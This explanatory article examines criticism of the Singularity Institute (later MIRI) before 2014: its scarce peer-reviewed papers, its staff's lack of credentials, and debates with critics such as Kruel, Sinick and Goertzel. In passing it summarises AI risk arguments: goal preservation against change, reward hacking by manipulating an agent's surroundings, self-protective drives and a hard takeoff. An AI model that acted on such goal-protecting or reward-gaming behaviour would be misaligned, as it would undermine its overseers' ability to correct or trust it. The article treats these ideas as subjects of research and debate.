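# Criticism of the Singularity Institute's research output and credentials before 2014

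## What was the Singularity Institute, and how did it work?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that aimed to ensure that any machines more intelligent than people would benefit humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded it in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Since January 2013 it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. For most of its first decade, the institute presented its ideas in blog posts, at an annual conference and in self-published documents. Few of those ideas went through peer review, in which independent experts assess a paper before publication. Critics, some of them sympathetic to its cause, cited this as a reason to doubt the institute's competence. They also noted that some of its researchers had no academic training in the subject and that academic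 AI researchers mostly ignored its work. The institute at first defended its practices, then changed several of them between 2011 and 2013.

### From building AI to making it safe

The institute began as a project to build AI quickly. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) used "Singularity" to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, and he wanted to bring it about as soon as possible. He thought nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a benevolent superhuman intelligence was the best protection against it. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less capable than a human but can repeatedly redesign itself, using its improved abilities each time. He set 2010 as the target date and preferred 2005. The plan called for a new programming language named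 Flare, an open-source AI project with an industry growing around it, and a nonprofit that would at first employ one or two developers.

The nonprofit was founded in July 2000. By the following spring, Yudkowsky had added a note to the plan calling much of it obsolete, because he now expected a private research team to design the seed AI. In April 2001 the institute became a tax-exempt charity and began accepting donations, as Yudkowsky (2001) told his mailing list in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*.

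In its own history, MIRI dates its turn towards safety to between 2000 and 2003, when Yudkowsky realised that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem in itself. The change was gradual. Yudkowsky was already considering the question by June 2001, when he released a long document called *Creating Friendly AI*, but the institute still meant to build one. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, the purpose stated on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

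Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that for some time he had accepted Friendly AI as a consideration without really believing that the project could fail. In late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, to the extent they were coherent at all, they would have led to disaster. He decided to stop and write no code until he understood the problem. He added that admitting this lowers a person's standing among AGI researchers, who respect running programs and, failing that, people who are ready to start programming.

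That decision matters for the later criticism because, without a program to demonstrate, the institute gave outsiders little to judge it by except its writing. It did not abandon programming entirely. It dropped Flare in 2003, but in 2008 it helped fund OpenCog, an open-source AI project that its director of research, Ben Goertzel, led until the institute lost interest and he stepped down in 2010. From that year, the first purpose listed on its tax forms was to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI.

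### Why the institute thought its work urgent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks, unlike a system built for one task such as chess. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for a highly capable AI whose goals are compatible with human welfare. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2009) described it as AI that acts benevolently because its goals match human values, which is a stronger condition than obedience or confinement.

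The argument for urgency is that machines overtake people in one field after another, and one of those fields will eventually be the design of AI. From then on a machine can improve itself, and each version is better than the last at designing the next, so the step from roughly human ability to something far beyond it might be short. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) uses the established name for this process, an "intelligence explosion". The resulting system's behavior depends on the goals its makers gave it, and high intelligence does not by itself make those goals humane. In December 2011, a month after he started running the institute, Luke Muehlhauser said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that nobody can try an intelligence explosion to see how it turns out. Someone therefore has to solve the problem of goals before anyone builds AGI, and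 since nobody knows when that will be, the work should start now.

Each step is open to dispute, and the last bears most directly on the institute's daily work. A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay objected that anyone who tries to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things. The commenter also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a less careful group would get there first. Another reader replied that there is no point in being first to build a system with the wrong goals. Both may be right. The disagreement is over how far theory can advance before the machines it describes exist, and the institute was betting that it could advance a long way.

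### The organisation in early 2011

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, and his notes are the most detailed account of how it worked at the time. Four people drew full-time salaries:

| Person | Role | Approximate salary | Main task in February 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Research fellow | $80,000 | Two books on rationality |
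| Michael Vassar | President | $60,000 | A proposed panel of experts to sort out the research on subjects such as nutrition |
| Amy Willey | Chief operating officer | $50,000 | Operations |
| Anna Salamon | Research fellow | $36,000 | Getting the group's ideas into academic venues |

Carl Shulman worked with Salamon on the academic papers, although the institute did not hire him until the end of that summer. Friendly AI theory was not a main task for either of the two salaried researchers that winter. The visiting fellows took on much of it.

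The institute set up a visiting fellows programme in 2009. It brought in people ranging from undergraduates to PhDs for two or three months at a time, according to MIRI's appeal to donors, *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010). Jasen Murray ran the programme. He and two longer-term researchers, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, received room and board plus $1,500 a month, while the others received only room and board. In early 2011 the fellows were trying to model "friendliness" formally and working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Some were thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations. De Blanc and Rayhawk were preparing work for that year's conference on AGI, which Google was to host.

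The staff sorted all this into three main kinds of activity. The first was groundwork for Friendly AI, where a central question was how to build a system that can keep rewriting its own source code without changing its overall goal. The second was getting published, which they wanted for prestige and contact with other intellectuals. They called the third evangelism. They put total spending at around $500,000 a year. This rough figure comes from a conversation, not audited accounts, but it fits the details. The four salaries add up to $226,000, and the fellows programme, at about $15,000 a month, would cost another $180,000 over a full year.

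The institute's best-known activity was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on future technology that it founded in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Speakers included the AI researcher Peter Norvig and the philosopher David Chalmers, so the institute had some contact with established academics, though giving a talk did not mean endorsing the institute. The 2010 meeting drew over 600 people, and by then the event was making a small profit. The institute's 2011 plan gave the Summit's attendance as "about 1,000", which was generous, since its own count for October 2011, in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011), was just over 900.

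Less Wrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI risk, was the other main channel. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning, morality and AI, known to readers as the Sequences. They first appeared on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog started by the economist Robin Hanson, and in February 2009 Yudkowsky used them to seed Less Wrong. By August 2011 the site had over 100,000 visitors a month, according to the institute, and many visiting fellows first heard of the institute there. Muehlhauser also argued that an AI organisation had reason to put so much effort into general rationality because experiments cannot settle questions about an intelligence explosion, so the people who study it have to be unusually good at noticing their own biases. Some donors and readers were unconvinced, and the institute was already planning to hand the rationality teaching to a separate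 organisation.

This mixture lasted until the end of 2012. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that for twelve years the organisation had "largely focused on movement-building". By then it had sold the Summit to Singularity University, an unrelated organisation, and passed its rationality work to the new Center for Applied Rationality. The sale also led to the Institute's change of name, because the buyer wanted to avoid confusion between the two organisations. MIRI (2013) added that the new name suited its move towards more technical research.

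### How academics publish

Whether the institute had "published" much depends on what counts, and academics rank the forms of publication quite sharply.

To publish a journal article, an author sends a manuscript to an editor, who passes it to two or more specialists, often without the author's name on it. They recommend rejection, acceptance or, very often, revision, and a paper may be revised several times before it appears. Muehlhauser estimated the resulting delay at between four months and two years.

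Refereed conferences assess papers in a similar way, but on a fixed timetable. Everyone submits by the same deadline, several reviewers score each full paper, and within a few months the organisers accept or reject it with little room for revision. Accepted papers appear in the conference's proceedings. Many other conferences choose speakers from short abstracts and publish nothing, so a talk at one of them is much weaker evidence of quality.

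In an edited volume, editors collect chapters on a theme, usually by inviting contributors. The editors review the chapters, sometimes with outside referees, so how much a chapter counts depends on the editors and the press. Yudkowsky published two chapters of this kind in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008).

A preprint is a manuscript that its author puts online before or during peer review, and it may later become a journal article. A working paper is a manuscript that an author or institution releases without outside review, sometimes with no plan to submit it anywhere. *Creating Friendly AI* fits the definition of a working paper, yet the institute's 2011 plan listed it among its "foundational publications" alongside one of the Oxford chapters.

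Disciplines also differ in which venue they value most. AI results go out of date quickly and other groups want to build on them within months, so researchers send their best work to a few conferences that reject most submissions. Hiring committees in computer science therefore give conference papers more weight than they would have in other fields. Philosophical arguments age more slowly and usually improve with a referee's objections and a rewrite, so philosophers try out drafts at conferences and save the finished version for a journal. The institute's subject lay across both fields. In 2009, for example, Shulman presented a paper on arms control and intelligence explosions at a European conference on computing and philosophy. An AI researcher looking for papers at the main AI conferences would not have come across it.

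### Main events, 2000 to 2013

Timelines supplies most of the exact dates; the institute's own pages confirm the founding year, the first workshop and the renaming.

- July 2000: Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
- June 2001: Yudkowsky releases *Creating Friendly AI*.
- 2003: The institute cancels the Flare programming language.
- May 2006: The first Singularity Summit takes place at Stanford University.
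- 2008: *Global Catastrophic Risks* appears, with Yudkowsky's two chapters.
- February 2009: Yudkowsky starts Less Wrong, and Vassar becomes president.
- February 2011: Karnofsky interviews the institute's staff for GiveWell.
- November 2011: Muehlhauser becomes executive director, seven months after arriving as an intern.
- May 2012: Karnofsky explains on Less Wrong why GiveWell does not plan to recommend the institute.
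- 11–18 November 2012: Four people attend what MIRI (2013) later called its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection.
- December 2012: Singularity University acquires the Summit.
- 30 January 2013: The institute becomes MIRI.
- April 2013: Springer publishes *Singularity Hypotheses*, with chapters by MIRI researchers and associates, and MIRI announces that it will do less outreach and more mathematics.
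- April to December 2013: MIRI holds five more workshops.

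## How many peer-reviewed papers had it published by 2011?

By its own count, the institute had published five peer-reviewed papers by 2011. It made the count in 2012 to show that its researchers had more peer-reviewed work forthcoming that year than in all earlier years combined, so it had little reason to inflate the older figure. Yudkowsky was the only staff member who wrote any of the five, and he wrote four. Daniel Dewey, a research associate (an outside researcher affiliated with the institute), wrote the other.

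### What the five papers argued

Yudkowsky's earliest refereed paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, is about how to build a mind and dates from the years when the institute still meant to build one. He announced the 2002 draft in *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, calling it the institute's "shot at the problem" of a general theory of intelligence. In the paper he described intelligence as a large system of specialised, interdependent parts, arranged in five levels: code, sensory modalities (sight, hearing and so on), concepts, thoughts, and deliberation. He then set out the advantages a machine mind might have over an evolved one, above all the ability to improve itself. The paper appeared in print as a book chapter in 2007.

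His next two papers are chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), an Oxford philosopher and a Belgrade astronomer, edited for Oxford University Press. He wrote them in 2005, according to *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a Less Wrong reader's review of the institute's tax filings and activities. "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks" reviews psychology experiments on errors in judgment. For example, people offer about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, and they judge an event more likely when they can easily recall a similar one. He argued that people make the same mistakes when they think about human extinction, and that learning about biases does harm if readers look for them only in their opponents.

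In the other chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", he warned against thinking of an AI as a kind of person, since possible minds vary far more than human ones. He also made the institute's usual argument that an AI's goals should be settled before anyone builds it, and added that an AI with the right goals could help with the other dangers the book covers.

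Yudkowsky returned to the question of goals in August 2011 at AGI-11, the fourth annual conference on AGI. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) started from the point that an AI is its code, so it does not look the code over and correct it to match what the programmers meant. An AI also would not normally want to change its goals later, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. It would therefore tend to keep its goals, whether they were good or bad.

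Yudkowsky's main example was a proposal by Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to make that happiness their goal. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill space with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and would not be fooled so easily. Yudkowsky answered that a machine learns a boundary around its training examples, which would not include the odd things a superintelligence could make. Even if that boundary excluded the microscopic faces, the machine would best meet its goal by making as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed. He also argued that leaving out a single value could be ruinous, just as getting one digit of a phone number wrong means the call does not reach the right person. He recommended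 that an AI learn human values in detail, partly by reasoning about how people think, but he gave no design for doing so. When a Less Wrong notice titled *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* linked to the paper, one reader called it "Mostly stuff we've heard before", though useful to have in one place.

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), from the same conference, took a more mathematical approach to the same problem. A reinforcement learner picks whichever action leads to the largest expected sum of rewards. Dewey pointed out that its final goal is always the reward, so it serves human goals only while its makers link the rewards to them. A clever enough agent could break that link, for instance by altering its surroundings so that rewards arrive whatever happens to people.

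He replaced the sum of rewards with utility functions. Each of these is a rule U that gives a number to a history h, the full record of what the agent does and observes. The designers do not know which rule is right, so they give the agent a pool of candidates, along with a way of working out how probable each one is in the light of the history. The agent then values a history at

Σ P(U | h) × U(h), summed over every candidate U,

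and takes the action for which it expects this quantity to be highest. What the agent observes is now evidence about its goal and no longer the goal itself. Dewey argued that as long as the probabilities obey the usual axioms, the agent cannot deliberately shift them towards goals that are easy to satisfy. He conceded that the choice of the pool and the probabilities is difficult and crucial, and he left it open. *Learning What to Value* had some influence all the same: *Superintelligence 21*, a post for a later online reading group, recommended it as "the main thing written" on value learning in AI safety.

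### How strict the refereeing was

The two conference papers have the best evidence of outside review. According to the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011), AGI-11 received 103 submissions and accepted 28 (27%) as full papers and 26 as short papers, a little over half in total. Dewey thanked "three anonymous judges" for their comments, which fits the usual procedure at a refereed conference.

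Both of the institute's papers were short papers of six pages, while a full paper usually had about ten. Mark Waser had a full-length paper whose title included the phrase "Simpler, Safer, and Wiser Than 'Friendly AI'". Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had two, one of them a formal study of agents that can modify their own code, which is close to the question the institute regarded as central. Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, who had been preparing work for the conference that winter, do not appear in its table of contents, although Dewey credited de Blanc with one of the ideas in his own paper.

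Yudkowsky's paper appears on the institute's list as "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", but the referees approved a six-page version titled "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI". A note in the proceedings describes that version as "a much-shortened form of a longer paper" on the institute's website.

There is evidence that the three book chapters were edited, but little that they were refereed. "Levels of Organization" appeared in Springer's *Artificial General Intelligence*, whose editors, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), wrote in the preface that they had gathered "papers from our colleagues". They explained what they had selected and why, but mentioned no referees. The contributors included established researchers such as Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and the volume also covered the editors' own AI project.

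Bostrom and Cirkovic thanked the physicist Cosma Shalizi for a close critical reading of an entire draft, and they too mentioned no anonymous referees. The book's website quotes a *Nature* review calling it "a mine of peer-reviewed information", but that compliment does not show how the editors assessed each chapter. University presses usually consult outside readers before they commit to a book, so this one may have received more scrutiny than the acknowledgements show. Even so, one reader for a 576-page book is a weaker check than several specialists who can each recommend rejecting a particular paper.

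Editors and organisers also had ties to the institute. Goertzel, its director of research by 2009, co-edited the 2007 book and sat on the organising and steering committees of AGI-11. Bostrom was soon writing with Yudkowsky. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), a draft for a Cambridge handbook, was still forthcoming that year, so it is not among the five. These ties don't prove favouritism, since few people worked on these questions and most of them knew one another. But the five papers are poor evidence that AI researchers outside that circle had examined the institute's ideas and found them sound.

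### Why the count could also be zero

In March 2011, Muehlhauser (2011) wrote in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* that the Singularity Institute (SIAI) had "no publications in established peer-reviewed journals" and that almost every other research institute of its age had some. He was a sympathetic outsider who had quit an IT job after the institute accepted him as a visiting fellow.

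His statement and the institute's list are both correct. When he wrote, AGI-11 was five months away and only the three book chapters existed. His statement remained correct after the two conference papers because neither was a journal article. Muehlhauser thought the difference mattered because many donors can tell a conference paper from a paper in a mainstream journal.

Some computer scientists would find that standard unfair because their field values selective conferences, but AGI-11 was not one of them. It was a young, specialised meeting, and the institute's papers were accepted in its easier category. Yudkowsky's paper was also a philosophical argument with no theorem or experiment, the kind of work philosophers publish in journals. Muehlhauser named several journals that would have suited the subject, including *Minds and Machines* and *IEEE Intelligent Systems*.

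### Papers per year and per researcher

The institute was eleven and a half years old at the end of 2011. Its rate of publication depends on which papers count:

| What counts | Papers | Period | Papers per year | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 5 | July 2000 to December 2011 | 0.43 | 2.3 years |
| Staff only, without Dewey | 4 | July 2000 to December 2011 | 0.35 | 2.9 years |
| In print when Muehlhauser wrote | 3 | July 2000 to March 2011 | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
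| Journal articles | 0 | July 2000 to December 2011 | 0 | none |

The institute's output was less steady than the averages suggest. It published no peer-reviewed work before 2007, and none in 2009 or 2010. Slow book publishing explains part of this, since the two Oxford chapters took three years to come out and "Levels of Organization" took five.

Output per researcher is harder to calculate because the staff changed in size, but the last three years allow a rough estimate. Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon were both research fellows from 2009 to 2011, a total of six researcher-years. The staff published one refereed paper in that time, the six-page one. Counting Carl Shulman's few months on the staff in 2011, Goertzel's time as director of research or any of the visiting fellows would lower the ratio. The count leaves out unrefereed work such as Yudkowsky's Sequences and his books on rationality,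 and for most of its history the institute made little attempt to put its work through review.

Schmidhuber, who ran an AI laboratory in Lugano, co-wrote six papers in the AGI-11 proceedings alone, more than the institute had published since its founding. Goertzel is on four. The comparison overstates their output, though, because Schmidhuber was an editor of the volume and a simple count gives him full credit for each paper, when he shared the work with members of an established laboratory.

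Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, was closer to the Singularity Institute in subject, and the two were partners in Less Wrong. A fair comparison would require counting its papers under the same rules. Even that count would be a poor measure of how much refereed work on AI safety either institute was producing, because the Oxford researchers held university posts, where careers depend on publication, and wrote about human enhancement and general ethics as well as AI.

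### What the institute released without review

The institute published most of its technical ideas without peer review. For example, Yudkowsky's long 2001 document *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features a benevolent AI would need and how its psychology would probably differ from a human's.

Three years later, in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky turned to what such an AI should aim for. Muehlhauser quotes the example Yudkowsky used to introduce the idea, in which someone wants a diamond that is in box B but mistakenly picks box A. The person wants box A in one sense but box B in another. He proposed that an AI should act on humanity's wishes in the second sense, doing what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", to the extent that their wishes agreed.

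"Timeless Decision Theory", a long manuscript from 2010, has a narrower subject that academic philosophers had already written about. The standard puzzle is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor offers a person an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the person to leave the open one behind. Followers of causal decision theory, which considers only what an act can cause, take both boxes because the contents are already fixed, and they leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should choose as if it were settling the result of the calculation it is carrying out. The predictor has already worked through that calculation, so the agent should take only the closed box and collect the million.

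The younger researchers mostly wrote for conferences on computing and philosophy. *SIAI—An Examination* lists their work from 2009. Besides his paper on arms control, Shulman presented "Machine Ethics and Superintelligence" with Henrik Jonsson and "Which Consequentialism? Machine Ethics and Moral Divergence" with Nick Tarleton. Rayhawk, Salamon and three others presented a paper on forecasting AI with probability distributions instead of stories, and Salamon gave an invited talk on forecasting at the Santa Fe Institute. The institute took the stricter approach and left all of these out of its count of five.

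De Blanc's work was the most mathematical. In "Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal Artificial Intelligence", a 2009 preprint, he considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about its environment. If there is no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, under his assumptions the agent's expected utility is undefined for every policy, so it has no basis for preferring one policy to another. The result is relevant to the kind of agent that Dewey analysed two years later.

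Some of this material reached referees through citations in other papers. The nine references in Yudkowsky's AGI-11 paper include a working paper by Tarleton on coherent extrapolated volition, a message from an email list and a website of jokes about computer users.

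## Did academics take its self-taught researchers seriously?

A few academics, most of them philosophers, took the institute's researchers seriously. AI researchers mostly ignored the institute, and those who knew its work well enough to comment often disagreed with it. Its staff lacked the degrees and university posts that would have led academics to consider their work by default. From 2010 onwards, supporters and critics argued on Less Wrong about how much this lack of credentials should count against the staff.

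### The staff's credentials

Yudkowsky did not attend high school or university. In August 2010 he told readers of Less Wrong that after finishing his book he planned to "learn math for a year", and then hoped to return to Friendly AI research for good. Muehlhauser rose from intern to executive director in seven months, taking over in November 2011. That month, Carl Shulman conceded in a Less Wrong discussion that the institute had no PhDs on staff and was "not well integrated with academia".

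Some people close to the institute had doctorates, including Goertzel in mathematics and Bostrom in philosophy. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that a capable AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources whatever goal its makers gave it.

None of them ran the institute's research, although Goertzel appeared to. In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he explained that as director of research he had directed nothing at the institute except OpenCog, his own AI project. He considered this ordinary for a small start-up, and he stayed on as an adviser after giving up the title. But a donor who saw a mathematician listed as head of research in 2009 would have wrongly thought that a conventionally trained researcher led the institute's own theoretical work.

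### Kruel's question

Alexander Kruel, a German reader of Less Wrong who wrote as XiXiDu, described the problem from a layman's point of view. He called himself poorly educated and was donating to the institute. In August 2010 he published *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, which drew over 500 comments. He wrote that he could follow much of the institute's reasoning but could not judge how far to believe it. The arguments supported one another, but consistent claims can still rest on nothing, which he called "a castle in the air". He could find no third-party examination or peer review and wrote, "Yet people are willing to donate considerable amounts of money."

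Since he could not check the reasoning himself, he looked at how better-informed people behaved. He asked why, if the danger was so great, Robin Hanson, Ray Kurzweil and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge were not using all their influence to warn the public, and why AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, had not signalled their support. Educated people he spoke to outside Less Wrong told him that the institute's scenario left too many questions open to justify neglecting nearer dangers. He asked whether he was expected to "just believe Eliezer Yudkowsky".

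Kruel claimed only that someone in his position had no good reason to think the institute was right, which is much harder to rebut than a claim that it was wrong. His list of silent experts was the weakest part of his case, because the people on it had little in common. A commenter quoted Vinge as having written that human extinction was one possible outcome. Hanson had debated the matter with Yudkowsky at length and remained unconvinced, so his disagreement is evidence. Nobody in the discussion showed that Minsky had considered the institute's arguments, and a layman learns nothing about an argument from the silence of an expert who has not looked at it.

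The original version of Kruel's post was even weaker. In it, he listed the claims he could not assess, including that Yudkowsky was the right and only person to lead the work, and appealed to the judgement of the novelist Charles Stross. He revised the text in January 2011 but kept its conclusions.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky was preparing for that month's Singularity Summit, so he answered point by point but in haste, and asked other readers to find the links. He mainly answered that Kruel had not read enough. He pointed Kruel to his debate with Hanson over whether a self-improving AI would gain power suddenly, and to his essays on quantum mechanics, which he thought would show that an idea that seemed to have no foundation could be "nailed down with shocking solidity". On peer review, he replied that scientists would have to read very long arguments and had no reason to bother: "There's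 no prestige payoff for them in it, so why would they?"

He also rejected uncertainty as a reason to hold back. He argued that a donor should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and give everything to the charity where a dollar does the most expected good. If Kruel found the claims hard to judge, he should assign them a lower probability and continue the calculation. This is the standard theory of rational choice, but Kruel was asking how to find the probability in the first place. Later in the discussion, a commenter offered a worked example that began with a 1% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. Kruel replied that he could not simply make up such a figure.

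Another commenter asked whether Yudkowsky's conclusions depended on a long chain of reasoning. If ten independent steps are each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 35%. Yudkowsky answered that the positive arguments were short and only the refutations of other people's mistakes were long. He called his central claims "antipredictions", meaning claims that sound bold only to people who start from a mistaken picture. For example, he claimed that most possible artificial minds would not run at human speed, and most would not share human values. One reader objected that these claims were antipredictions only by comparison with the metal men of science fiction. The reader thought that, by any reasonable definition of a mind, most possible artificial minds would be neither friendly nor unfriendly.

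That objection matters for the question of expertise. Yudkowsky's argument works if designers choose a mind roughly at random from all possible minds. AI researchers do not choose their designs at random, and their experience might help answer whether their methods would still miss human values.

The tone of the reply did the institute some harm. Yudkowsky remarked that anyone who hadn't read enough to see that Stross "isn't in our league" would naturally not trust the institute. One commenter answered that Yudkowsky had picked the easiest target and that Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was a better example. Norvig had far stronger credentials than Yudkowsky and, according to the commenter, thought attempts at AGI were pointless until after another twenty years of progress. Asked for the source, the commenter did not have it to hand. On authority alone, the commenter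 said, it was "flat out no contest". Another reader complained that Yudkowsky had more or less called people stupid for doubting him.

When Yudkowsky learned that Kruel was a donor, he apologised. He explained that he had mistaken the post for an excuse to stay on the sidelines, and that he gave criticism much more consideration when it came from someone who was helping. His explanation shows that the institute's staff did some of the same sorting they disliked in academics. With limited time, they used a person's standing to decide whose objections deserved a careful answer.

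### Sinick's criticism

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who posted as multifoliaterose, took up the subject in the same month. He shared the institute's concern about existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival, and wanted academics to take them seriously. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), he accepted that governments and universities neglected these risks largely out of shortsightedness, but he thought the institute was making matters worse because its public statements drove away the people whose interest it most needed. He objected above all to Yudkowsky's suggestion that his own work was worth more to humanity than almost anyone else's. In 2014, Sinick described his picture of the institute as somewhat unrepresentative.

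In the comments, Sinick said that staff should not express controversial views without abundant evidence. A defender answered that Yudkowsky had been supplying that evidence since 1997, in writings at least as long as ten novels. Sinick replied that he had read about a thousand pages of them and found much insight but nothing that established the claim. He saw no reason to expect the rest to be different.

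Sinick treated what he had read as a sample, which is reasonable if the case for the institute was spread through the essays. It would be less reasonable if a few documents contained the case, and he asked his opponents to name any that did. Each side was left waiting for the other, because the defenders thought a critic should read everything before judging, while the critics thought an organisation asking for money should be able to say where its argument was.

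Other commenters thought the rule would require Yudkowsky to lie if someone asked whether his work was the most valuable available and he believed it was. Sinick replied that organisations commonly keep such opinions to themselves until asked and, more importantly, that he believed the claim was false. Another commenter attributed part of the disagreement to ethics. If the lives of all future generations count, reducing the risk of extinction is worth more than almost any present good, but most people do not accept that way of counting. Academic qualifications would not have settled the disagreement to the extent that it was about ethics.

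One participant who had dealt with the institute's staff saw a longer-term danger in Yudkowsky's treatment of Kruel. This person thought the staff had fallen into the habit of dismissing criticism whenever they doubted the critic's credibility. The habit was justified up to a point, but it meant that fewer and fewer objections reached them, which made it easier for them to keep their existing beliefs.

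### When credentials are good evidence

A credential is a substitute for checking a person's work, so its value depends on how people earn it and what question they are trying to answer. A doctorate in AI shows that examiners found someone able to do original research in a field where programs either work or fail. That experience helps a person judge whether a proposed method would work, but it is less help in judging whether a machine far more intelligent than people would be dangerous, because in 2010 nobody had observed such a machine.

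Kruel had asked for a calculation as transparent as those that scientists make about other catastrophes. A commenter contrasted AI with asteroids, where researchers can rely on stable orbits and the record of past impacts preserved on the Moon. Anyone who doubts an asteroid expert can check the forecast against that record. No comparable evidence existed for self-improving machines, so an AI professor's confidence that they were harmless deserved less weight than an astronomer's estimate of the chance of an impact. But Yudkowsky lacked that evidence too, so its absence gave a layman a reason to be less sure of the professors but no extra reason to believe the institute.

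Experts' silence is harder to interpret than their disagreement, because stigma or fear of a public backlash might lead them to keep their worries to themselves. The philosopher David Chalmers began writing about an intelligence explosion after the institute invited him to speak at its 2009 Summit. According to a commenter in Kruel's discussion, Chalmers thought human-level AI by 2100 somewhat more likely than not, and considered a disastrous outcome a serious possibility. Chalmers reported that the subject carried a stigma because of its association with science fiction and the early failures of AI. The commenter added that AI researchers feared a public reaction like the one against genetically modified crops.

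Even allowing for this excuse, experts' silence could be evidence against the institute's argument. Suppose that an expert who had examined the argument and accepted it would say so publicly only one time in five. Silence from ten experts would still be about nine times as likely if none of them accepted the argument as if all of them did. Kruel was therefore right that silence counted for something, provided that the experts had examined the argument and that each decided independently whether to speak. Neither condition was clearly met. There is little sign that most AI researchers had read anything by the institute, and a stigma affects everyone in a field at once, so their decisions may not have been independent.

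Credentials matter least when outsiders can inspect the work, and any competent mathematician could check Peter de Blanc's proof about unbounded utility by reading it. But the institute planned to develop a theory of safe AI with a small group of people, partly in private, and to rely on that group's judgement about when the theory was sound. Outsiders had only the researchers' reputations to go on in assessing that judgement.

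In November 2011, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often wrote on Less Wrong, said he feared that a team would prove an AI design safe and that the proof, or the definition of safety behind it, would turn out to be wrong. This still happened regularly in cryptography after decades of work on how to do such proofs, and he expected AI to be harder. Shulman hoped to build a team that would abandon a line of research if it couldn't show the design to be safe. Another participant was confident that people like himself would be very unlikely to build a dangerous AI, because he could tell whether he understood something. Academic training and review exist largely because people often misjudge what they understand. They do not catch every error, as Dai's example shows, but a group without them needs some other outside check.

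### The missing argument

Goertzel knew the institute and its arguments. He had worked with it, spoken at its Summits and at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He published his post on the "Scary Idea" in October 2010, after readers influenced by the institute had left many comments on his blog hoping that his project would fail before it killed everybody. One of them said that building an AGI without being certain of its safety was comparable to committing the Holocaust.

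By the "Scary Idea" he meant the claim that anyone who develops advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe will very probably bring about the end of humanity. He agreed that AGI could in the worst case wipe people out. He objected to "very probably", for which he had not seen a clear logical argument "laid out anywhere". He offered to revise the post if someone sent him a link to one. In the meantime he put the argument together himself, from conversations and scattered writings:

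- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with values only roughly like ours would soon drift into having little respect for them.
- A sudden intelligence explosion, or "hard takeoff", is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff will very probably end badly unless it starts from an AGI designed to be provably friendly.

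Goertzel accepted that the conclusion followed from these premises, but he doubted all of them except the claim about random minds, which he found plausible. He thought human values were fairly robust because they had changed a great deal through history and already took many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before a machine had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress towards that point to be gradual. He had no strong view on how a takeoff would end, and expected experiments with early systems to give a better idea.

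He also doubted that a proof of safety was possible. Any proof about the real world would depend on assumptions, including ones about physics, which scientists revise. It would also require a mathematical definition of friendliness, and people mostly understand their own values through experience, not formulas. He proposed building simple AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot servants, and studying their behaviour before deciding whether to go further. He pointed out that someone who accepted the Scary Idea would reject this plan, since one of the early systems might take off.

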